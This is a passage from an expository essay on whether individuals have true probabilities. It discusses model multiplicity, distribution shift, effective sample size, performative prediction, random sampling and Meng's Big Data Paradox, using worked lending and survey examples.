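| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

Höltgen and Williamson summarise these results by saying that gaps of 20 to 40 percentage points are common between near-optimal models. This is fair for the whole range of such models, but any two of them may differ that much for only a few people. Both columns can be true because errors about a few people barely change average loss. Under squared error, a forecast that is 20 points off adds 0.04 to a person's expected loss. If forecasts are that far off for 1.2% of people, the average rises by less than 0.0005, and many different groups could make up that 1.2%.

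Near-optimal models disagree more about some people than others. In the rearrest data, switching between them could change the predicted risk by 20 points or more for 98% of Hispanic people, compared with 49% of white people and 39% of Black people. Across the data sets, a change that large was possible for fewer than 10% of people with more than 20 exact matches in the data. The models disagree mostly about people who lack a good-sized reference class of their own.

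Höltgen and Williamson found that models can also disagree because they learned from different years of data. Using US census data on income from the four largest states, they trained one model on data from 2017 and another on data from 2014 to 2017. Both then made predictions for people surveyed in 2018. With a tuned version of gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, the two models were nearly equally accurate, but about 10% of their predictions differed by at least 10%. The disagreement was greater in smaller states and for more finely detailed models. Höltgen and Williamson don't specify whether they measured the differences in percentage points, so for a forecast of 50%, a 10% difference could mean 10 points or 5.

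They take this as evidence that the supposedly true probabilities depend on which population we choose. Sampling and the amount of data explain part of the gap, since two models trained on different random samples of the same year would also disagree somewhat, and the four-year model had more data. But we still have to choose which years to use, and the accuracy scores gave almost no reason to prefer one choice over the other.

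### Chance or missing information

A defender of true probabilities can say that these models are all imperfect estimates that would converge with enough information. The alternative is that some of the uncertainty would remain whatever we knew. In a group where 30% default, the best single forecast has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If a new feature splits the group into equal halves with default rates of 50% and 10%, the error falls to the average of 0.25 and 0.09, which is 0.17. So at least 0.04 of the original error came from missing information, and the remaining 0.17 may or may not have the same source.

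The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results came out in 2020, was a large test of how far information can improve predictions. Social scientists had followed 4,242 American families from a child's birth and collected almost 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. The organisers asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They released the outcomes for half of the families and scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. In total, 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

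Compared with predicting the average for everyone, the best entries reduced squared error by about 20% for school grades and material hardship, but by only about 5% for the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four variables did almost as well. The teams used very different techniques, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best entry's were to the actual outcomes.

The Challenge is good evidence that these data and methods don't predict individual lives well. It is much weaker evidence that the remaining variation is chance, which no data or methods could predict. With about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, the teams had too little data to discover a complicated pattern. Some of what mattered may also have happened after the child turned nine.

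Outcomes alone can't settle whether one person has a true probability, which was also Gillies's objection to single-case propensities. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) point out that rain records would look the same whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or God had picked the wet days at random before the start of time. If someone could forecast better than 50%, we would know that some information had been missing, but if nobody can, both explanations remain possible. Physicists have a well-tested theory that gives each radium atom no more than a probability of decaying, but nobody has such a theory for children's grades.

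When we already know about people's surroundings, information about each individual can also add less than we might expect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the Dropout Early Warning System that Wisconsin ran from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 features of each student in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the probability of graduating on time, and sorted the students into low, moderate and high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly ten years of the system's data and predictions, and found that it ranked students accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the evidence was also consistent with no effect.

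They then argued that a simple rule based only on a student's school and district could direct help as efficiently as individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that in highly segregated Wisconsin, data about whole schools or districts predict dropout as reliably as the individual scores do. Höltgen and Williamson cite the study as a warning that belief in true individual risks can make people overrate help aimed at individuals. That is a reasonable warning about policy, but the study doesn't show that students have no individual risks. Perdomo and colleagues say their argument holds even if individual predictions are highly accurate.

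### Reconciling two models

Roth and Tolbert accept that data can't determine the probability for one person alone. But they argue that a lender or hospital that makes predictions about thousands of people is in a better position, because a large disagreement between two models is a clue to where one of them is wrong. The lender or hospital therefore doesn't have to accept two equally good models that disagree about many people.

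Their argument relies on a procedure they developed with Weinstein. Suppose two lenders have models A and B, and 10,000 new records that neither used to build a model. The lenders treat a gap of more than 10 percentage points between the models' predictions as a disagreement.

1. They find that the models disagree about 2,000 applicants. A gives the higher forecast for 1,200 of them, and B for 800.
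2. They take the 1,200. A's forecasts for these people average 30%, and B's average 15%. Whatever the actual default rate is, at least one of the averages must be wrong by 7.5 points or more.
3. They count the defaults. There are 312, or 26%, so B is too low by 11 points.
4. They add 11 points to B's forecast for each of the 1,200. B's average squared error over all 10,000 applicants falls by 0.12 × 0.11², or about 0.0015.
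5. They look for disagreements again, and repeat until the models disagree about only a few people.

The procedure ends because each correction lowers one model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, and squared error can't go below zero. The corrected models are also more accurate than the originals. This doesn't contradict Watson-Daniels and colleagues, because they compared models of one fixed type, and the correction can change a model's type. For example, B may start as a logistic regression and no longer be one afterward.

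The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each person. Roth and Tolbert estimate that models with a squared error of at most 0.1 could agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, after about 800 corrections on 34,000 records. These estimates leave out large constant factors. With those included, the proof by Roth and colleagues allows up to 25,600 corrections at these settings, and guaranteeing agreement on even 90% of cases takes about a billion records. Such bounds are usually very pessimistic, so a real lender would probably need far fewer records, but 34,000 aren't guaranteed to be enough.

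Roth and colleagues also discuss an imaginary man called Kasey, who is among the few people about whom the models still disagree. Roth and colleagues can't say what his true probability is. But because there are few people like him, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favourable to them. That seems a sensible policy even for someone who thinks there is no true probability.

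The procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that their predictions will be true. If two models both give every applicant a 10% chance of default, the procedure has nothing to correct, even if some applicants are certain to default. Similarly, the Fragile Families teams' predictions were already close to each other but still far from the outcomes.

Höltgen and Williamson object that the proof assumes sampling with replacement, where the same person can be drawn more than once. In practice, the people a lender will assess next are not the people in its records. They conclude that the procedure can't guarantee that predictions will keep improving for people whose profiles are unique and don't appear in the records. In their view, Roth and Tolbert's framework already assumes a distribution, and with it a fixed set of features and a true probability for each profile.

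Roth and colleagues answer part of this. Their framework allows every true probability to be 0 or 1, so it doesn't assume that chance plays any part in people's lives. They also say that the guarantee would be the same if the records included the position of every molecule in a person's body. The procedure doesn't need anyone to appear twice, either. It uses only averages over large groups, and drawing with or without replacement makes little difference when the records are a small part of a large population.

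But the guarantee is limited for a single person. However much the lenders record about the dentist, the procedure corrects the forecast only by placing the dentist in a large group on which two models disagree, and different models would produce different groups. The proof also assumes that the records and the future cases are random draws from the same source. If next year's applicants come from a different source, two reconciled models can agree about them and both be wrong.

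## How social data change over time and react to predictions

A model trained on past census data can become less accurate within a few years. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained a model on US data from 2014 to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on data from each year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly over time. Höltgen and Williamson repeated the experiment in the four largest states, training ten models of each kind on different random subsets of the 2014 data to see how much the results depended on the sample. Accuracy fell in each later year, by about as much as in the national data.

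Part of the decline in accuracy probably happened because the cut-off stayed at $50,000 while pay rose. By Ding and colleagues' figures, about 24% of Americans earned more than that in 1994, compared with about 37% of the workers in the 2018 data. A worker with the same recorded features was therefore more likely to earn above the cut-off in 2018 than in 2014. But rising pay can't explain all of the decline, because accuracy also fell on most of the other tasks they tried, which include predicting who has a job and who has recently moved house.

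### Models that get worse with age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured the same kind of decay in 32 data sets, which covered the next day's weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the next day's price of 11 shares. They simulated thousands of launches by picking a random date, training a model on the year before it, and testing the model some time after it. They tried four kinds of model on each data set, and error grew with the model's age in 91% of the 128 combinations, even though they had left out data sets with sudden changes.

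On the same weather data, a neural network forecast well for a year and then deteriorated badly, while a simple linear model stayed accurate for several years. The same change in the data harmed one model much more than the other. Vela and colleagues go too far in concluding that ageing is a different phenomenon from drift in the data. If the test cases were i.i.d. draws from one fixed distribution, a finished model would have the same expected loss on every later day, so a loss that grows with age is evidence against i.i.d. data.

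More accurate models can also lose accuracy faster as the data change. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested many models on decades of school portraits, shopping reviews and scientific abstracts. The models that were most accurate on data from their own period relied on fine details, which tended to change most over time. For example, hairstyle may be an excellent clue to a pupil's sex in portraits from one decade and a poor one in portraits from another.

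Sometimes data change because people collect them differently. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small language models on web text from single years and tested them on other years. The models did worse as the gap between the years grew, and worse still when the test text came after the training text. The mix of websites in these collections changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, which gathers the pages, widened its coverage, so the web itself need not have changed much that year.

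### What distribution shift theory adds

Researchers usually describe such changes as distribution shift. They suppose that the old records came from one distribution and that the new cases come from another. Holzinger and Colletti set out the standard vocabulary. In covariate shift, the mix of features changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. In concept drift, P(Y|X) itself changes. The lender's table shows why the difference matters:

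| | Share who missed a payment before | Default rate among them | Default rate among the rest | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Next year, covariate shift | 40% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Next year, concept drift | 20% | 45% | 7.5% | 15% |

The overall rate rises to 15% either way. Under covariate shift, the lender's forecasts of 30% and 5% are still right, and the lender can work out the new overall rate just by counting the applicants who have missed a payment. Under concept drift, both forecasts are too low, and the lender can't tell this from the application forms. A test of the ranking wouldn't detect the problem either, because the lender would still rank applicants in the right order.

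Both kinds of change can happen at once and partly cancel. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) describes American mortgages after the 2008 crisis. Banks became stricter, so the people with low credit scores who still got loans had better records in other ways, and the default rate dropped. But a model from before the change predicted that 2.4% of borrowers with scores below 706 would default in 2010, and 2.77% did. Lending to a given kind of person had become riskier, which the falling default rate alone would not show.

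Höltgen and Williamson object that this approach depends on the relationship between "two abstract entities", and that the shift can be almost arbitrary if each conditional probability is based on two or three people. Their three borrowers with a rare, favourable profile show how this can happen. If the two who defaulted are in the old records and the one who repays comes next year, the default rate for that profile "drifts" from 100% to 0%, even if nothing about the economy has changed.

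This objection doesn't apply to the mortgage comparison, because that comparison concerns a large group whose defaults anyone can count. The distinction between the two kinds of shift is therefore worth keeping for groups of that size. When only a few people share a profile, nobody can tell whether a change in their outcomes comes from drift or chance.

*Predicting data value before collection* (2025) extends the theory to changes with too many causes to list, such as everything that alters the health of Californians over several years. It assumes that each data source randomly gives more or less weight to parts of one fixed distribution. The error of an estimate then has two parts, one that shrinks as the source supplies more records and one that doesn't. This is a useful way to plan for error, but it still relies on a fixed distribution behind the changing ones.

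### When 10,000 loans count as 99

More records also fail to help when one event, such as a recession, affects all of them. We can calculate how much information this costs. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of any two loans, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always share the same fate. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances, plus a covariance for every ordered pair. With n loans of variance σ², that makes nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

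σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of m independent loans has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is called the effective sample size. For 10,000 loans with a correlation of 0.01, it is 10,000/100.99, or about 99. If 10% of loans default on average, the standard error of the estimated rate is 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points if the loans were independent.

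| Number of loans | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 36 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 36 |

The effective sample size never exceeds 1/r, no matter how many loans there are. The last column is the correlation in the invented country with good and bad years. One year of loans there gives as much information about the long-run rate as 36 independent loans would.

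A correlation of 0.01 between two borrowers' defaults is realistic but hard to notice. If each borrower has a 10% chance of default, it raises the chance that both default from 1% to 1.09%. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) uses 1.37 million loans that the American company Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018, whose yearly default rate ranged from 13% to 27%. As a crude estimate, a spread that wide over 11 years suggests a correlation of about 0.01. All 1.37 million loans would then give an estimate of the long-run default rate about as precise as one from 1,000 independent loans. The company may have caused some of the spread by changing whom it lent to.

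How much information is lost depends on the question. 10,000 loans from this year are plenty to estimate this year's default rate, because the recession is part of what the lender wants to measure. Comparisons within a year also lose less information, since a recession affects people with and without missed payments alike. The effective sample size matters when the lender wants to use these years to learn about other years.

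Making more loans doesn't give a lender data on more recessions. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) estimated how much longer defaulting borrowers with high credit scores take to default than those with low scores. Its estimates at 13 different dates ranged from 3% longer to about twice as long. They varied because of a single episode, the financial crisis. Borrowers with high scores defaulted late during the crisis, and loans from those years dominate the records that are old enough to use.

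### Pissarides's unemployment model

The formula for effective sample size takes the correlation as given, as if something produced good and bad years at a steady rate. Cartwright argues that probabilities need a machine to generate them, and she asks what such a machine would require in a labour market. Her example is a 1992 model by the economist Christopher Pissarides of why unemployment can persist after the shock that caused it, in which she counts 16 assumptions.

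Every worker in the model is in the job market for exactly two periods, first as a young worker and then as an old one. The two generations are always the same size, and every job lasts one period. A young worker produces 2 units, as does an old worker who had a job in the previous period. An old worker who was unemployed produces only 2y, where y is less than 1 if skills fade during unemployment. Employer and worker split the output equally, and employers open jobs until one more would not cover its cost. If f was the probability of finding a job in the previous period, an employer's average share of the output per hire is

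[1 + f + (1 − f)y]/2.

Suppose that unemployed workers lose half their skills, so y = 0.5. If 90% of workers found jobs last time, an employer can expect 0.975 per hire, compared with 0.875 if only 50% did. Employers therefore open fewer jobs after a bad period, and the next group of workers is less likely to find one. If skills don't fade, y = 1 and the average is always 1, so the effect disappears.

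Together, these assumptions determine only the direction of the effect, not its size or the probability of finding a job. Even the direction changed in a second version, where Pissarides kept the number of jobs fixed and assumed that the long-term unemployed search less hard than others. A bad period then raised the next period's chance of finding a job, because there was less competition for each vacancy. Cartwright concludes that we shouldn't assume every situation has a probability distribution.

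The example doesn't quite support that conclusion. One of the 16 assumptions is that there is a probability of meeting a job, so the others don't create that probability but make it possible to derive how it behaves. An economist could reasonably say that the two generations are there to simplify the algebra, and that a real labour market can have a job-finding rate without them. But the model does show that the relationship between one year's unemployment and the next year's can change sign with how hard people search for work, which nobody holds fixed. A lender who estimates the correlation between loans from one decade's data has the same reason to doubt that it will apply in the next.

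### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecast can also make the future differ from the past. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people react to a published forecast and can make it false.

In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecast can account for people's reaction to it. Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if the polls predicted a tie, but loses 0.2 points for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%, because some supporters then don't vote. A forecast of 52% would be wrong, because the candidate would get 51.6%, but a forecast of 51.67% would be correct.

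Such a forecast always exists if the reaction has no sudden jumps. Let g(p) be the result when the pollster publishes p, where both are between 0 and 1. Then g(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must be zero for some p, and a published forecast of that p comes true. This is a simple case of a fixed-point theorem.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Their framework replaces the single data-generating distribution with a distribution map, which assigns a distribution to every possible predictor. If the lender adopts rule f, the data come from D(f). Each possible rule therefore has its own version of the lender's table, with its own weights. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey with the same main title,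 states that, contrary to standard theory, the data-generating distribution is "not fixed and external to the prediction problem".

Suppose the lender charges a group more interest when its forecast is higher, and the extra cost pushes some borrowers into default. If the lender forecasts a default rate of q, the group's actual rate is 5% + q/2. A forecast of 5% leads to a rate of 7.5%. The lender updates the forecast to 7.5%, and the rate rises to 8.75%. If the lender keeps updating, the forecast approaches 10%, where it matches the actual rate.

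The 10% forecast is performatively stable, which means that no other forecast would do better on the data that the 10% forecast produces. The 0% forecast is performatively optimal, which means that it has the lowest loss when each forecast is scored on the data it produces itself. For a forecast q, the expected squared error on that data is 0.05 + 0.4q, so it is 0.09 at 10% and 0.05 at 0%. The 0% forecast is wrong, since 5% of borrowers still default, but it keeps interest low, which makes defaults rarer and outcomes easier to predict.

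Suppose a city publishes the probability that a road will be congested, and drivers react so strongly that the actual probability is one minus the forecast. If the city publishes 30%, the probability is 70%. If the city corrects its forecast to 70%, the probability becomes 30%, and further corrections alternate between 30% and 70% forever. Only a forecast of 50% matches the actual probability.

The true probability of congestion depends on the city's forecast, and every value from 0 to 100% is the true probability under some forecast. Asking for the probability before the city publishes anything makes sense only if publishing nothing is one of the options. If all the city's roads work this way, the only correct forecast is 50% for every road on every day. If the city published it, the records would look like tosses of a fair coin, and a statistician who saw only those records might conclude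 that congestion is random and that the forecasts have no influence on it.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The 1954 papers proved that self-consistent forecasts exist but did not show how to find them, and their argument fails if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people react. Such jumps are common in practice. A school may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can make a large difference to a student near the threshold.

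*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) solves both problems. A forecaster repeatedly publishes a prediction rule, sees an outcome and adjusts the rule, using an algorithm that keeps its forecasts calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. After n rounds, the final predictor picks one of the n rules at random for each new case. Perdomo proves that its forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and within each group on a list chosen beforehand, up to an error that shrinks like 1/√n, the same rate as for data that don't react to forecasts. This holds however abruptly outcomes respond to forecasts, and the algorithm is fast enough to run in practice.

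The guarantee is weaker for small groups. With 100 groups, a million rounds and 95% confidence, one version of the theorem limits the error to about 0.021. But that figure is a group's average error multiplied by its share of the population, so in the worst case the forecasts for a group with a tenth of the population could still be off by 21 percentage points on average. Another drawback is that the school has to act on its forecasts about real students during these rounds, while it is still learning. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) tries to reduce the number of times a forecaster has to deploy a new model.

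The theorem still assumes that the features are i.i.d. draws from a fixed distribution, and that people with the same features always react to the same forecast in the same way. So performative prediction lets the distribution depend on the forecaster, but only through a fixed law. A recession midway through the million rounds could change that law. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers predictions that change people's features as well as their outcomes. It proves that a forecaster reaches stability with any algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero, where regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule. This result also assumes a fixed law for how the distribution depends on the forecaster.

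Perdomo then shows that a calibrated predictor can be nearly useless. In his example, the event's probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. But if a forecaster alternates at random between 50% and a number barely above it, the average forecast equals the average outcome. A check that treats almost identical forecasts almost identically will then find practically no error.

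These forecasts have an expected squared error of about 0.25, the same as the variance of the outcome, so they explain none of the variation. They are the worst possible forecasts in this example. If the forecaster published 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the expected squared error would be 0.01. But the calibrated predictor is also stable, so no other rule looks better on the data it produces. The forecaster could discover the improvement only by publishing a very different forecast and seeing how people react.

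Publishing 100% would also have an expected loss of 0.01, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is a student dropping out of school, the two forecasts score equally well under squared error, even though publishing 100% would lead almost every student to drop out. The school would need a loss that also depends on how many students graduate.

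## Where real random sampling does happen: surveys, experiments and data splits

A lender can use a random number generator to sample from its own list of borrowers, even though it can't ensure that the borrowers themselves come from a fixed distribution. The generator is as good a chance set-up as a roulette wheel, and it works the same way however much the borrowers change or influence one another. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) identify random selection as the key idea behind the modern theory of both surveys and experiments. Machine learning researchers also use it when they shuffle their records before splitting them into training and test sets.

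### Drawing from a fixed list

Suppose a lender has the paper files of 10,000 past borrowers, 900 of whom defaulted. Nobody has counted the defaults, and reading every file would take too long, so an auditor picks 400 files at random, giving every possible set of 400 the same chance. Each borrower has already either defaulted or not, so only the choice of files is random. Statisticians call this design-based inference because the probabilities come from the design of the sample.

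The number of possible samples has 728 digits. On average they contain 36 defaults, which is 9% of 400, and the standard deviation of the default rate across all of them is

√((1 − f) × S²/n).

Here n is the sample size, f is the fraction of all the files that are in the sample, and S² is the variance of the outcomes in the full list (dividing by one less than the number of files). With n = 400, f = 0.04 and S² ≈ 0.09 × 0.91 ≈ 0.082, the standard error of the sample's default rate is 1.4 percentage points. The factor 1 − f, called the finite-population correction, makes the standard error zero if the auditor reads every file.

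About 96% of the possible samples contain between 25 and 47 defaults, so their default rates are within 2.75 percentage points of the true 9%. This figure comes from counting combinations of files, without any assumption about why people default.

The length of the list hardly matters. With 10 million files and the same default rate, the estimate from 400 random files would have a standard error of 1.43 points. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Xiao-Li Meng, 2018) compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough whatever the size of the pot, as long as the soup is well stirred.

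Correlated defaults don't harm the estimate either. The auditor wants the default rate among these 10,000 borrowers, not in other years, so 400 random files still give an effective sample size of 400, even if a single recession caused most of the defaults.

In practice the auditor has one sample and doesn't know that the true rate is 9%. If 40 of the 400 borrowers defaulted, the estimate is 10%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 7.1% to 12.9%. Jerzy Neyman proposed the term "confidence interval" for such ranges in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of possible samples, whatever that rate is. Unlike the subjectivist lenders' forecasts, the calculation needs no starting weights on different default rates. Neyman credited this breakthrough to Fisher and called it "not less than a revolution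 in the theory of statistics". The 95% describes the method, so the auditor would still need starting weights to say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 7.1% and 12.9%.

*On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) describes sampling from an infinite population, the alternative to the design-based approach, as "largely allegorical". Fisher's infinite hypothetical population is a clear example. The design-based approach does assume, though, that people's answers don't depend on how the investigator surveys them or who else takes part. That assumption is safe for paper files but less so for interviews.

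When Neyman wrote, many statisticians thought they could do as well by purposive selection, deliberately choosing groups that seem to resemble the whole population. According to the statistician Ken Brewer, the International Statistical Institute had accepted both methods in 1925. Neyman's main target was a sample that Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani took from the Italian census of 1921. The authorities were going to destroy the original forms, and the two statisticians had to decide which to keep for later research. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts to match the country in its main characteristics. They had rejected random selection because 29 random districts had only about an 8% chance of coming within 1.5% of the national average income. Neyman remarked that they had practically settled the choice of method by deciding to sample whole districts, since they could have sampled from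 Italy's 8,354 much smaller communes instead.

The sample turned out badly, and Brewer recounts that Neyman used its failure to argue against the method. Gini and Galvani could match the sample to the country only on characteristics they had thought to check. Random selection tends to balance all characteristics, including those nobody recorded.

### Choosing at random whom to treat

Random selection can also show cause and effect, such as whether a reminder call from the lender prevents default. Each borrower has two potential outcomes, one if the lender calls and one if it doesn't, and we can observe only one of them. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) compares this missing outcome to the missing data in a survey, which has no information about people outside the sample. Because one outcome is always missing, some uncertainty remains even when the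 researcher observes the entire population, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out.

If the lender chooses at random whom to call, the outcomes of the borrowers it calls are a random sample from the list of outcomes with a call, and the outcomes of the other borrowers are a random sample from the list of outcomes without one. The default rate in each group estimates the rate for its whole list, and the difference between the two rates estimates the average effect of calling. Neyman worked out this approach in 1923, before he applied it to surveys.

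Fisher's randomisation test assumes even less. Suppose a lender calls 10 of 20 borrowers, chosen at random. One of the 10 defaults, compared with six of the 10 it didn't call. If the calls had no effect on anyone, the same seven people would have defaulted whomever the lender had called. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 people out of 20. In 286 of them the lender calls none of the seven defaulters, and in 5,005 it calls exactly one. So if the calls did nothing, the probability of at most one default among the borrowers called was 5,291/184,756, or 2.9%. This calculation doesn't assume that the borrowers are independent or come from any distribution.

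The test applies only to the hypothesis that the calls affected nobody, which is stronger than the hypothesis that they made no difference on average. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) warns that if we keep the observed outcomes fixed and reshuffle who was treated, we may misjudge how much the experiment's results would vary. As an extreme example, suppose 10 of the 20 borrowers default only if the lender calls, and the other 10 default only if it doesn't. Whichever 10 the lender calls, the two groups will have the same number of defaults. But if each group has five defaults, reshuffling those 10 defaults gives the groups unequal numbers 66% of the time.

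The experiment has the same limit as the audit. It measures the effect of a call on the borrowers in the list, in that year's economy, and next year's borrowers may react differently.

### Meng's identity

Many data sets contain whoever happened to apply, answer or click. Meng derived an exact formula for the resulting error. Let R be 1 for the people we have data on and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the fraction of the population with R = 1. Let Y be the outcome and σ its standard deviation in the population.

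The average outcome among the recorded people is the population average of R × Y, divided by f. If we subtract the population average of Y, we get the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Therefore

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between being recorded and the outcome.

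This is algebra, so it holds for every sample, random or not. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 borrowers choose to answer an online questionnaire, and 20 of them have defaulted. Their default rate is 5%, which is 4 percentage points below the 9% rate for all 10,000. The second factor is √(0.96/0.04), or 4.9, and σ is 0.286, so ρ is about −0.029. It is negative because defaulters were less likely to answer.

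When the investigator selects people at random, ρ is rarely exactly zero, but its average square is 1/(N − 1), where N is the size of the population, so its typical size is 0.01 for 10,000 people and 0.0001 for 100 million. As the population grows, ρ shrinks just enough to cancel the growth of the second factor, which is why the auditor needed no more files for a longer list. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows.

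To see how much this matters, compare the squared error in the formula with that of a random sample of m people from a large population, which is σ²/m on average. The two are equal when

m = f / ((1 − f)ρ²).

With a correlation of 0.005 and data on 1% of the population, m is 0.01/(0.99 × 0.000025), or about 404. The formula doesn't include the size of the population. The table gives results for a yes-or-no question on which the population is evenly split. Its margin of error is the one a researcher would report after mistaking the data for a random sample.

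| Population | People recorded | Reported margin of error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 0.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 230 million | 2.3 million | 0.06 points | 2.5 points |

All three data sets are about as informative as 400 random cases, but the researcher with 2.3 million records would be by far the most confident. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

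Meng's figure of 0.005 is realistic. It comes from a large online survey about the 2016 US presidential election, in which Trump supporters were slightly underrepresented. If the survey reaches 1% of voters, a correlation of that size arises when 95 of every 10,000 Trump supporters take part and 105 of every 10,000 other voters do. We can't detect this difference from the survey data alone, because R is 1 for everyone in the data. Meng could estimate the correlation only because the election results showed the true vote shares.

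Researchers often try to correct such samples by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Meng argues that this often reduces the error, but that for large populations it is unlikely to get the correlation down to the level of a random sample.

By his formula, large non-random data sets can still be useful. Suppose the choice is between a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate and administrative records covering 80% of the population. The records give the better average unless their correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. If the records covered only half the population, the limit would be about 13 times. In both cases, the choice depends on a judgement about correlations that can't be calculated from either data set.

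Höltgen and Williamson apply the identity to machine learning by putting a predictor's errors in place of Y. The gap between the average error in the records and the average error in the whole population then depends on whether the records favour cases with high or low errors. For example, a lender learns the outcomes only of loans it approved, and its predictor may do much worse on the people it turned down. The lender could find out by approving a small random share of them, at the cost of some extra defaults.

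### 250,000 answers a week

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook ran a survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week in the United States. Facebook invited a random sample of its active users. But not every American uses Facebook, and the people invited could choose whether to respond.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared the survey's results with official counts of first vaccine doses. By May 2021 the survey's estimate of the share of adults with at least one dose was 17 percentage points too high. They calculated that a week's answers in April gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A correlation of about 0.01 between answering the survey and being vaccinated is enough to produce a 17-point error, because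 the survey reached only 0.1% of American adults each week.

A much smaller poll by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos did better. It had about 1,000 responses per round, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos had recruited its panel by drawing postal addresses at random, and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. Two of three other small or medium-sized online polls also missed the official figure, so small surveys aren't automatically better.

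It is hard to say exactly what went wrong with the Facebook survey. Its weights corrected for age and gender but not for education or race. People without a four-year college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and their share of the sample was nearly 20 points too low. But a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round did correct for education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by 14 points in May.

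Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied on behalf of the team that ran the Facebook survey. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination, but said they had designed it to detect local changes quickly, and that it could do so as long as its bias stayed roughly constant. They also found that a random survey would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as theirs did in the summer of 2021.

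Both sides have a point, because Meng's identity measures the error in one average and, as Meng himself stresses, data quality depends on the purpose. But in this case the bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. And as Bradley and colleagues note, the survey team had published national estimates of vaccine uptake. The same answers were as informative as fewer than 10 random cases for one question and more than 15,000 for another, and nobody could have guessed either figure from the number of responses, 250,000.

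### Learning from an urn

Random selection can also support conclusions about rules that a program has learned. The simplest way is to split the data. Suppose a lender shuffles 10,000 records, trains a rule on half of them, and tests it on 400 chosen at random from the other half. A record the rule gets wrong is counted in the same way as a file with a default in it. If the rule is wrong on about 9% of the 5,000 records it wasn't trained on, the error rate measured in the test again has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

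The error rate on the training records is usually too low, because the lender tuned the rule to them. In the 1970s and 1980s the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik developed a theory of how far the two error rates can differ. His theory assumes that the records are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Höltgen and Williamson adapted one of his theorems to a finite population by counting possible draws from an urn, which removes the need to assume a distribution.

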